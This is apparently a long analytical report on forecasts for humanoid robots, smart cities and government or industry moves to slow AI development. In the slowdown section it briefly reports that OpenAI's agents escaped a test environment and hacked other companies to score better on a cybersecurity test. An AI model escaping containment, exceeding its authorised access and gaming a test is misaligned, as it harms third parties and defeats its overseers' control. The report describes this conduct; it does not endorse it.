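A recent test by Figure shows that robots can do some chores in unfamiliar homes but still often fail. In September 2026 the company published results from 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that its Helix 2.5 model had never encountered. Genbeta's *Brett Adcock, CEO de Figure AI y joven gurú de la IA* reports that robots had to pick up toys, fold towels and make beds, and that an attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. A model first trained on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 9% for one trained from scratch.

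The sixfold difference is good evidence that more data about human behaviour helps robots cope with new places. But Figure ran the test itself, and only the homes and objects were new. The robots had already trained on these chores elsewhere, so the result doesn't show how they would handle a new chore, such as cleaning an oven. At a 56% success rate, a robot that made the bed every morning would fail about three times a week.

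### What still limits them

Hands are the hardest part to build. Fingers must be soft enough to hold delicate objects and tough enough for constant wear, and Musk notes that a robot's skin does not heal. Tesla's engineers also worry about the reliability of the custom gears. The sensors have improved, however, and those in Figure 03's fingertips can detect a force equal to the weight of three grams, according to Yeniçağ's *Figure 03 insansı robot 9 günde 560 kilometre yol yürüdü*.

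Factory work also requires far more reliability than a demonstration. At BMW's pace of 72 parts an hour, a robot handles 720 parts in a ten-hour shift. A 99% success rate would mean about seven mistakes per shift, any of which might stop the line, while a 99.9% rate would mean fewer than one on average. The robot also has to last, and Musk says one problem Tesla still has to solve is making sure that Optimus does not wear out after a month of use.

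One Figure robot walked on a treadmill for nine days, powered by a cable. In the parcel demonstration, Figure's robots sorted 249,560 packages in about 200 hours, or one every three seconds, but they took turns because each had to recharge after three to four hours. If charging takes an hour and a half, a company needs 14 or 15 such robots to keep ten workstations running. UBTech claims that its new Walker S3 runs for up to eight hours and that a battery swap takes 30 seconds, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸人形機器人加速商業落地 整機出口將翻倍增長*. If both claims hold up in daily use, companies would no longer need most of the extra robots.

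A better battery would do less to fix safety. A fence keeps people away from an ordinary industrial robot, and cutting the power usually stops it. A two-legged robot needs power to balance, so cutting the power could make a machine of about 60 kilograms fall on someone. Wheels avoid much of this danger, which may be one reason Agibot and Galbot use them on industrial models. Companies need agreed safety standards before they can certify humanoids to work beside people without barriers, and the federation counts the need for these standards among the main obstacles to wider use.

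All these limits affect the cost of an hour of useful work:

cost per hour of human-equivalent work = (price ÷ lifetime working hours + supervision and upkeep per hour) ÷ speed relative to a person

A humanoid system costs 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech koruna, roughly $100,000 to $240,000, according to a study by the consultancy Nexery cited by Centrum.cz. The examples below assume that a system costs $150,000, lasts three years and works at half a person's speed, and that a supervisor costs $40 an hour. They leave out repairs and electricity.

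| Case | Hours worked a year | Robots per supervisor | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used about as much as Figure 02 at BMW | 1,250 | 4 | $100 |
| Used nearly around the clock | 6,000 | 4 | $37 |
| The same, with a $60,000 robot | 6,000 | 4 | $27 |
| The same, with a $150,000 robot that needs less supervision | 6,000 | 20 | $21 |

In this example, better reliability therefore saves more than a 60% price cut. Nexery expects prices to fall to about $60,000 by the end of the decade, when it expects robots in labour-intensive plants to pay for themselves within a year. No company has yet published evidence of a factory humanoid paying for itself.

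### From yearly production to robots in 2035

To estimate how many humanoids will be in use in 2035, a forecaster needs this year's production, its growth rate and the robots' service life. If every robot lasts L years, the number in use at the end of 2035 is the total production of the last L years. With P robots built in 2026 and growth of g a year:

production in 2035 = P × (1 + g)^9

robots in use = production in 2035 × (1 + 1/(1 + g) + … + 1/(1 + g)^(L−1))

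The table starts from Counterpoint's forecast that makers will ship more than 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026. The last column compares the result with the world's roughly 3.7 billion workers.

| Growth a year | Production in 2035 | In use if they last 3 years | In use if they last 5 years | Robots as a share of workers (5 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 370,000 | 0.9 million | 1.3 million | 0.03% |
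| 50% | 1.9 million | 4.1 million | 5.0 million | 0.14% |
| 70% | 5.9 million | 11 million | 13 million | 0.36% |
| 100% | 26 million | 45 million | 50 million | 1.3% |

When production grows quickly, service life has little effect on the number of robots in use, because most of them are new. The growth rate matters much more. If production grew by 50% a year, there would be about as many humanoids in 2035 as there are industrial robots today. If the number of industrial robots keeps growing by 9% a year, it will reach 12 million by then.

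A robot can work longer hours than a person, so a headcount may understate its contribution. If each does the work of two people, the United States, with about 160 million workers, would need 8 million humanoids to reach the earlier threshold of a tenth of working hours in a named country. That is more than the whole world would have at 50% growth.

Humanoids alone are therefore unlikely to meet the work threshold by 2035, though software agents in offices might make up much of the shortfall. Four more years of 50% growth would bring the world total to about 25 million by the end of 2039. To meet the threshold then, the United States would need about a third of them, all doing productive work.

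Production could also grow much faster than 50% a year. Tesla has installed most of a line designed to build a million robots a year, and Musk expects the line to take at least a year to reach full speed. If Tesla built a million robots in 2028, that would be almost nine times the world total in the 50% case. If superintelligent AI designed and built robots, production could stop following the trend altogether.

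### Bank forecasts and Rodney Brooks

Most forecasters expect growth above 50% for the rest of the decade. Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million shipments by 2030, according to The Straits Times. IDC (2026) expects more than 510,000. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 from China alone, excluding robots that companies build for their own use, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Omdia forecasts 2.6 million in 2035, according to Gizmochina (2026).

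| Forecaster | Yearly shipments | Growth needed from 50,000 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 446,000 in 2030, China only | 73% a year |
| IDC | 510,000 in 2030 | 79% a year |
| Bank of America | 1.2 million in 2030 | 121% a year |
| Omdia | 2.6 million in 2035 | 55% a year |

Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 humanoid shipments in 2026 will probably prove too high by Counterpoint's count. The firm recorded 38,000 in the first nine months, so makers would have to ship 52,000 in the last quarter, more than three times as many as in the third. The forecast could easily come true by the Chinese industry body's count, so forecasts of humanoid shipments are testable only if they specify whose count to use.

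In October, JPMorgan raised its forecast of Unitree's 2028 sales from 41,000 robots to 111,000, according to 聯合新聞網's *上市後首份季報 宇樹科技第3季淨利潤年降17.3%*. It also raised Unitree's expected share of the world market from 8% to 21%. Dividing sales by share gives a world market of about 510,000 robots before the change and 530,000 after it, so the bank had become much more optimistic about Unitree but only slightly more optimistic about humanoids in general.

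JPMorgan upgraded Unitree's shares at the same time and cited Unitree's chairman, who now expects a breakthrough in physical AI within one to three years. He has an obvious interest in that view. Banks earn money when clients trade shares and when companies list, and research firms such as IDC and Omdia sell their reports to the industry they cover. These incentives don't make the forecasts wrong, but they give the forecasters little reason to be pessimistic.

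Rodney Brooks, a roboticist formerly at MIT, is the best-known sceptic to have attached dates to his predictions. He published them on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every January since. He expected dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030, and hoped they would be by 2040. For a robot that could find its way around almost any American home, he predicted a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035.

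None of those dates had passed when he published his January 2026 scorecard, so it could not yet show whether he was right. In it, he also predicted that robots in practical use would remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036. Figure's test in 30 homes fits his earliest date, but it did not establish that the robots could manage stairs or work in almost any home. "No earlier than" predictions also have an advantage, because only an early success can prove them wrong.

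Brooks has a commercial interest too. He co-founded iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots and would benefit if buyers decided against legged ones.

His predictions concern what robots can do, while the banks forecast how many robots companies will ship, so both could be right. Makers could ship a million humanoids a year as guides, performers and sources of data even if the robots' hands remained too clumsy for most jobs. The share of humanoids that goes to industry is a better test of a robot workforce than the number shipped. Early in 2026 Counterpoint predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of humanoid installations in 2027. In the first half of 2026, factories and warehouses took 18%, and in December Counterpoint still described their use of humanoids as proof of concept.

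## Testing forecasts of smart cities against what was built

Glenn's forecast that AGI would manage waste, flood control and millions of vehicles is a forecast about smart cities. A smart city uses sensors and shared data to run services such as traffic signals, energy and waste collection. Companies and governments have announced smart cities for more than twenty years, so there is a long record to check.

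### The parts of a smart city

Woven City, Toyota's test town near Mount Fuji, has all the usual parts. The examples in the middle column come from Dnews' *Η Toyota και η Woven by Toyota παρουσιάζουν νέες τεχνολογίες AI*.

| Part | Example in Woven City | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras in vehicles and on traffic signals | Little, since they mostly record |
| Shared data | A platform that combines data from across the town | Little, since it mostly stores data and controls access |
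| Software that predicts or controls | Models that interpret images and predict how people will move | Nearly all of it |
| Services | Safety information for pedestrians and drivers | Depends on the software's predictions |

Most of this AI does narrow tasks, and some smart-city equipment needs no AI at all. In Songdo, a new district of Incheon, South Korea, underground pipes suck household rubbish out of the buildings.

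General models are starting to do some of the narrow jobs. Woven City's image software is a vision-language model that can describe events in ordinary sentences. Toyota plans to release a version by the end of 2026 that also analyses why those events happened, according to 24tv.ua's *Що тестують у місті майбутнього Toyota Woven City*. As with robotaxis, though, doing one job well is not evidence of AGI.

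### Five planned cities

| Project | Original plan | Planned population | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songdo, South Korea | About $40 billion, finished by 2015 | 65,000 residents and 300,000 workers in its business district | About 200,000 residents in the wider district, but fewer jobs than planned |
| Masdar City, Abu Dhabi | $22 billion, finished by 2016 | 50,000 | Partly built, with thousands of residents; completion moved to 2030 |
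| Quayside, Toronto | C$1.3 billion from Sidewalk Labs, announced in 2017 | A few thousand | Sidewalk Labs withdrew in 2020 without building it |
| The Line, Saudi Arabia | $500 billion, announced in 2021 | 9 million | Work halted until after 2030 |
| Woven City, Japan | No official total cost, announced in 2020 | About 2,000 | About 100 residents |

Songdo came closest to its plan and succeeded as a place to live, but its technology aged quickly. Developers put video-calling screens in many flats, and smartphones soon made them unnecessary. Masdar City's planners wanted driverless pods to replace cars throughout the city. They built a short pilot line, then dropped the larger network as costs rose and ordinary electric cars improved.

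Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned a Toronto neighbourhood full of sensors. Its privacy adviser Ann Cavoukian resigned in 2018 because the company would not guarantee that everyone collecting data there would immediately remove identifying details. The company withdrew from the project in May 2020 and blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic.

The Line was planned as a pair of mirrored skyscrapers 170 kilometres long. The Independent's *Why it could be the end of The Line* gives the original budget as $500 billion, and later projections passed $1 trillion. By 2024 planners had cut the first phase to 2.4 kilometres, or 1.4% of the full length, according to El Observador's *Qué pasó con The Line, el megaproyecto más futurista del mundo*. In May 2026, *Saudi's NEOM halts work on The Line until after 2030* (Martin, 2026) reported that the developer had postponed further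 work. NEOM, the region that includes The Line, once aimed for 1.5 million residents by 2030 and now aims for at most 100,000. Saudi Arabia has not formally cancelled The Line, but *The Line wird immer kleiner* (Hochwarth, 2026) describes it as still at a standstill in October. The Line was supposed to showcase AI, but demand for AI is now drawing investment away from it as the Saudi sovereign wealth fund moves money into ports and data centres.

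Woven City opened in September 2025. About 100 people in 50 households have lived there since April 2026, and Toyota expects around 300 eventually, according to *Toyota startet erste Projektphase in Modellstadt Woven City* (2026). News On Japan's *Toyota Futuristic City Begins Recruiting Residents* reports that some 25 more households will move in for two years from March 2027. About 160 people, some of whom live in neighbouring towns, test products. By late September, 11 households had robots that tidy up and carry things. Toyota has started building a second phase, according to iMagazine's *Poligon Toyoty wychodzi poza mury* (2026).

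Toyota has built a working laboratory, but volunteers in a company town can't show whether voters in a large city would accept the same cameras or pay for them. The five projects are also a poor guide to how often ordinary upgrades succeed, because they are famous partly for their ambition.

### Upgrades to existing cities

The best-known upgrade is City Brain, which the Chinese company Alibaba developed in Hangzhou. It combines video from junctions with the locations of cars and buses, and it coordinated more than 1,000 traffic signals by early 2019. CNN (2019) reported that Hangzhou, once the fifth most congested city in China, had fallen to 57th, and that Alibaba credited City Brain.

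The ranking is weak evidence for that. A city can improve its rank because traffic gets worse elsewhere, and Hangzhou was also extending its metro in those years. *Optimizing Urban Mobility in Hangzhou* (2025) found better traffic flow on the pilot corridors and much faster emergency responses. This evidence is more direct but covers only part of the city. Wang Jian, a leading proponent of City Brain, goes much further in a UN-Habitat report (2026) of which he was the main author, calling data a "new resource" on par with land and energy.

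A small field test in Pittsburgh is easier to judge because its design is clear. *Coping with Large Traffic Volumes in Schedule-Driven Traffic Signal Control* (2019) compared two versions of a program that times signals by treating approaching groups of vehicles as jobs to schedule. Researchers ran the existing version at 23 junctions from 4 to 6 p.m. on three weekdays in July 2016, then ran a new version, designed for heavy traffic, at the same junctions and times the following week. The average queue was 15% shorter with the new version.

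The existing version already adapted to traffic, so the 15% improvement came on top of any gains it had already made. But each version ran for only six hours in total, and the trial had no similar set of unchanged junctions for comparison. If traffic was lighter in the second week, that could explain some of the improvement. The result is encouraging, but too limited to support a forecast for a whole city.

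### Why cities adopt slowly

City equipment lasts a long time. If a city replaced its signal equipment only when it wore out after 20 years, about a third of it would still be old at the end of 2039. New software can sometimes run on old equipment, but many junctions have no detectors to count waiting cars. *Traffic light optimization with low penetration rate vehicle trajectory data* (Wang, Jerome and colleagues, 2024) reports that many American signals still follow fixed timetables because vehicle detectors are expensive to install and maintain.

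Buying anything new also takes time, because a city usually has to write a specification, invite bids and find money in its budget. By then the product may be out of date. Departments have also bought systems from different companies over the years, and these often can't exchange data. The Hangzhou case study lists compatibility with older systems among City Brain's difficulties, along with data governance and public trust.

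Public trust is a problem because the same cameras that count cars can follow people. Privacy campaigners warned that City Brain could be used for surveillance, according to The Week's *How Alibaba's City Brain is solving traffic congestion*. Networked equipment also gives attackers a way in. In 2014, University of Michigan researchers, with a road agency's permission, showed they could control a network of nearly 100 traffic signals because its radio links were unencrypted and its devices used default passwords. Such an attack could do more damage in a city that puts several services under one AI system.

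Large projects often outlast the politicians who approve them. In 2018 a newly elected government in Ontario dismissed three directors of the public agency that had chosen Sidewalk Labs. Better AI might help a city write its specifications or connect its old databases, but it can't settle who should control the data or stop a new mayor from cancelling the contract.

### The case for upgrading without rebuilding

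Optimists reply that cities no longer need to rebuild anything, because sensors are cheaper, cars already transmit their positions, and language models can do much of an engineer's routine analysis.

Wang and colleagues tested part of this argument in Birmingham, Michigan, in 2022. They retimed signals using location data from General Motors cars, without installing any roadside sensors. Their model tracks each queue with a simple rule:

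queue now = queue a moment ago + arrivals − departures

Only a small share of cars report their positions, so in any one cycle of the lights the system might receive data from only one car or none. It therefore estimates the usual queue by combining several weeks of trips as if they had all happened in a single cycle, then searches for timings that would shorten that queue. The new timings cut delays by up to 20% and stops by up to 30%. Those are the best results, not averages, and the researchers included staff from General Motors and the county's road agency. Still, the test covered all 34 of the city's signals, most of which had no detectors, so it is good evidence that signals without sensors can be upgraded.

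Miovision, which sells traffic technology, has added a language-model assistant that engineers can ask in ordinary language which junctions are performing badly and why (Miovision, 2026). A separate program then creates many possible timing plans, keeps the best and varies them to look for better ones. Engineers review the result and send it to the signals remotely. Miovision claims this makes retiming up to 50% faster.

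Cities usually retime a signal every three to five years, at a cost of $3,000 to $5,000 per junction. At the midpoints of those ranges, retiming all 320,000 American signals would cost about $320 million a year. Wang and colleagues put the annual cost of congestion at those signals at $22.9 billion, so retiming would pay for itself if it reduced congestion costs by 1.4%. Price therefore can't be the main reason that cities retime signals so rarely. A more likely reason is that the data has to be collected by hand, which these new tools make unnecessary.

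Some cities already let AI adjust traffic lights directly. In Beijing, a large AI model analyses traffic and can produce about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds. The system lengthens green lights by 1 to 15 seconds when a junction is congested. Average speeds rose by about 21% at 13 junctions, according to 北京日报's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). A year after the pilot began, the system was running at only 19 junctions in a city of more than 20 million people, and the newspaper gives no results for six of them.

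Engineers may soon have better data too. *Multisensor Data Fusion Optimizes Traffic Flow and Intersection Safety* (Thomas, 2026) describes a tool from a US national laboratory that combines camera, radar, laser-sensor and vehicle data to monitor intersections.

As optimists argue, a city can now improve its traffic signals without rebuilding its streets, which makes narrow AI in city services by the 2030s quite likely. This is weaker evidence for AGI running a city, because signals are unusually easy to upgrade. They already have electronic controls, and engineers can measure the result within days. Waste collection, by contrast, also needs trucks and crews, and flood control may need new drains.

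### How to check a smart-city claim

In May 2026 a public authority in northern England announced that new signal technology had cut waits by 50% at some congestion hot spots, in Tees Valley Combined Authority's *More Than Six Months Of Waits Slashed On Tees Valley Roads* (2026). Four questions help to show what such a claim amounts to:

1. **What is running?** The technology operates 196 signals at 57 coordinated sites, so it is well past the stage of a plan or a simulation. Simulated results can look much better than those on real streets. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Urban Mobility*, for example, AI-controlled signals cut waiting times by 48% in a computer model.
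2. **Who uses it?** Every driver who passes through these sites does, usually without knowing it. But the authority's main figure, 5,000 hours saved in a year, comes from only six monitored sites.
3. **What does it decide without a person?** The signals adjust to live traffic by themselves. The area also has a live computer model of its roads, which its maker says runs with "no human involvement" in Aimsun's *Award-winning Digital Twin Cuts Delays and Improves Bus Reliability for Tees Valley*. However, the responses it triggers include signal plans that people approved beforehand, so its freedom is limited.
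4. **What changed, compared with similar places?** The 5,000 hours come to about 2.3 hours per site per day. If 20,000 vehicles passed through each site daily, the average saving would be 0.4 seconds per vehicle. The 50% cut must therefore apply to a few places or times of day, or to waits that were already short.

The comparison with similar places matters most, because traffic changes for many reasons. Police in Shanghai reported that an AI model had raised average speeds by 12.9% at 360 junctions, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026). Suppose speeds at similar junctions without the model rose by 8% over the same period, perhaps because more people took the metro. The model would then have raised speeds by only about 4.5% (1.129 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 1.045).

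Where no similar junctions exist, researchers can compare similar times instead. *A Causal Inference Approach to Eliminate the Impacts of Interfering Factors* (2023) used a matching method to estimate how fast traffic would have moved during a holiday season without a new signal system. Eastbound traffic was slower with the new system, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A simple count of successful junctions could easily have omitted this result.

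To meet Glenn's forecast, a city would also need a single AGI directing both traffic and waste collection. City Brain already connects traffic management with emergency services, but it is a narrow system. The company NationX plans to use Woven City to test a platform closer to Glenn's idea, which would combine data on residents and infrastructure to find the best decisions for the whole town. Even if it works there, someone would still have to persuade cities about ten thousand times larger to adopt it.

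## Whether companies, governments and the public will allow it

A city might refuse to adopt an AGI, and people could also decide that nobody should build one. Companies might hold back their strongest models, governments might ban them, and voters might reject AI that other people find useful.

### What a forecast assumes about a slowdown

Many of the shortest timelines, including the AI Futures Project's, do not account for a deliberate slowdown. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) gives a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence "without any slowdown interventions". To turn such a date into a prediction of what will happen, a forecaster also has to estimate how likely a slowdown is, when it would start and how much delay it would cause.

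The phrase "without a slowdown" can also mislead. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of asking how a Democratic win in the next election would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. Crashes might be more common after Democratic wins without the wins causing them, for instance if a weak economy led to both. Similarly, governments are most likely to intervene when AI is advancing alarmingly fast, so the futures in which nobody intervenes may be mostly those in which AI disappointed. ASI could therefore be less common in those futures than it would be if everyone left the companies alone. It is safer to first forecast what would happen if nobody intervened, then assume a slowdown is more likely in the futures where AI advances quickly.

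### What people inside the companies have asked for

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives also signed. By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). It doesn't restrict AI development or commit anyone to slowing it. The signatories wanted the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

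A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies to score better on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause model training.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made more detailed proposals on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before going further, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. He rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

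These rules would bind companies only if Congress passed them. Anthropic has adopted a weaker version for itself, with a 14-day wait that exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The company has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

Some critics think the plan goes too far. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei offers no way to control the officials who would have the power to shut AI down. He also expects the largest companies to shape the rules in their favour.

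Others think the waiting period is too weak. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and even a 60-day wait delayed it by only about four months, because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which would be only slightly worse. The figures depend on a forecasting model with a poor recent record, but the reason for the short delay is convincing.

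Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, doubts that Anthropic will fight for the plan. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports his complaint that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Whether Anthropic backs a strong bill in 2027 will be better evidence of its intentions than the essay.

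### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved.

OpenAI would base the limits mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

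perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If the model gave every correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, as if it were picking at random among eight words. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a company would need stronger safeguards as its models' perplexity fell.

The proposal is voluntary, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits. Pachocki acknowledges that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a limit.

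### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies promised four layers of checks: controls on their models, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* (2026) quotes the text, which says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time.

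The accord does not limit what companies may build or how fast. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (2026) reports that it is not legally enforceable and that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing. Senator Elizabeth Warren argues that technology billionaires cannot police themselves, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord will probably lead to more audits, but it gives forecasters little reason to change any predicted date.

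### The bills in Congress

Only a law could bind every American company. Four bills were before Congress or in draft in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three newest. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | What it would restrict | Main limit on its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bans superintelligence permanently, and pauses advanced AI until a new federal agency has set rules | Fewest likely votes |
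| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Use of models that fail government standards, even inside a company; could also cap the growth of capabilities | Most measures start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models without approval | No direct limit on the pace of development |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Release of models the regulator finds dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Sanders and Casar, would affect both forecasts because it uses the looser definition of superintelligence, which includes AGI. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said when the bill was introduced that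 it was unlikely to pass, citing competition with China and Trump's resistance to federal oversight.

The Democrats' victory in November improved the odds for all four bills, but probably not by enough. They will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A bill normally needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, that would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, names three Republican senators who have led the push for action on AI. He thinks an override would be hard at today's level of concern, but that Congress could pass popular measures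 such as tighter security for AI models.

Opponents also object on principle. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that a president with the power to shut down dangerous models could use it against companies whose models produce output the government dislikes. This risk is a good reason to define "dangerous" precisely and let courts review each decision, but it is a weaker objection to a rule that treats every company alike.

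Trump's opposition has stopped weaker rules than these. In Utah, a Republican legislator wrote a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent, then failed in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The legislator later beat a sitting senator with 69.5% of the primary vote, so supporting AI safety rules evidently did not ruin him with Republican voters.

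### Why competition makes a slowdown difficult

Even executives who want a slowdown have reason not to go first. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. Each still gains customers, investors and researchers by racing, whatever the other does, so both race unless they have an agreement and each can check that the other is keeping it. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that OpenAI wrote this logic into its safety rules in 2025, saying it might relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

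Companies can still show some restraint despite competition. OpenAI paused training again in September to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). That pause lasted weeks, and Anthropic's planned delay would too. They show that a company will give up some of its lead, but much less than a year's progress.

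China makes a long pause even harder. Amodei estimates that the leading American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies stopped completely and Chinese companies kept their present pace, the first ASI would arrive only 6 to 12 months later. The delay could be longer if Chinese companies depend on copying American advances, or if the United States cut off their supply of chips. Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown because he fears losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*.

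In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same gap. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so the two countries need a deal. The AI Futures Project has proposed one in which each country regulates its own companies and can verify what the others do. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect, so verification looks feasible. Getting governments to agree is harder, and the AI Futures Project puts the chance of something like its plan at 5–20%.

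In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a higher figure, a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction might not slow AI development, because a company could keep using an unreleased model for its own research.

A disaster could change the politics quickly. The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event does happen by then, they gave an even chance that it would come by 2035. These estimates imply about a 31% chance by 2035, but only about 16% by 2031, which covers the dates that worry Lifland and Jurkovic most.

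### How much a possible slowdown moves the median

Suppose a forecaster starts with a median of early 2028 for ASI if nobody intervenes, as Jurkovic does. The rest of the curve is illustrative: a 45% chance by the end of 2027, 65% by 2028, 73% by 2029, 79% by 2030, 83% by 2031 and 86% by 2032. If F(t) is the chance of ASI by date t without a slowdown, p is the chance of a slowdown and d is the delay it causes, then:

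chance of ASI by date t = (1 − p) × F(t) + p × F(t − d)

The median is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. The table compares a one-year delay, roughly what the United States might achieve alone, with a five-year delay, which would probably require a deal with China. Any slowdown is assumed to start immediately.

| Chance of a slowdown | Median with a one-year delay | Median with a five-year delay | Chance of ASI by the end of 2030 with a five-year delay |
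|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | March 2028 | March 2028 | 79% |
| 10% | June 2028 | July 2028 | 71% |
| 25% | August 2028 | March 2029 | 59% |
| 40% | October 2028 | January 2032 | 47% |
| 50% | November 2028 | May 2032 | 40% |

If a slowdown delays ASI by five years, raising the chance of a slowdown from 25% to 40% moves the median arrival date back by almost three years. At 40%, scenarios without a slowdown add only 60% × 83%, or just under 50%, to the total chance of ASI by the end of 2031. The total doesn't reach 50% until ASI also arrives in some of the delayed scenarios. The chance of ASI by a fixed date changes much more smoothly, so it is the better number to report.

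A 5–20% chance of an international deal, the range given by AI Futures, moves the median date for ASI only to between May and November 2028. The effect is larger if governments act mainly when AI is advancing fast. A 25% chance of a slowdown moves the median to March 2029, or to spring 2030 if the slowdown happens only in futures where ASI would otherwise have arrived by the end of 2028.

A slowdown also has to start in time. If the SAFE AI Act became law in mid-2027, most of its measures would take effect around the end of 2028. On this forecast, there would be a 65% chance that ASI already existed by then, unless the government had used the bill's emergency powers, which would take effect almost immediately.

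### What the public thinks

Polls suggest that most Americans would welcome a slowdown in AI development. In figures Wiblin cites, 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think too slowly. Four in five Americans, and almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules even if the rules slow development.

People can give such answers without acting on them, so how they vote is better evidence. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Wiblin ranks AI lower, as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash. Many winning candidates had promised to deal with data centres, and the party that gained most now controls six more state governments. People who use chatbots every day can still oppose a data centre because it affects their town. If enough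 places refused data centres, companies would have less computing power to build ASI and serve the public.

A slowdown would not have to take away the AI people already use. Rodriguez notes that ChatGPT would still work if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow. So for someone who thinks today's models are almost AGI, a pause would barely lower the chance that AGI is part of daily life by the 2030s. It could even raise that chance by giving offices and cities time to adapt to one generation of AI before the next arrived.

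### Whether familiar machines win people over

Some forecasters expect robotaxis and household robots to prepare the public for AGI. That will happen only if using a machine makes people trust it more and their trust extends to much more capable machines.

A survey could easily seem to show that riding in driverless cars makes people approve of them, even if it doesn't. Suppose 40% of a city's adults like the idea of driverless cars and 60% do not. Half of those who like it take a robotaxi, compared with a tenth of those who don't, and the ride changes nobody's mind. Out of every 100 adults, 26 have taken a ride, and 20 of them already liked the idea. Of the other 74, only 20 like it. The survey would show 77% approval among riders and 27% among everyone else, a gap of 50 percentage points that the rides did not cause.

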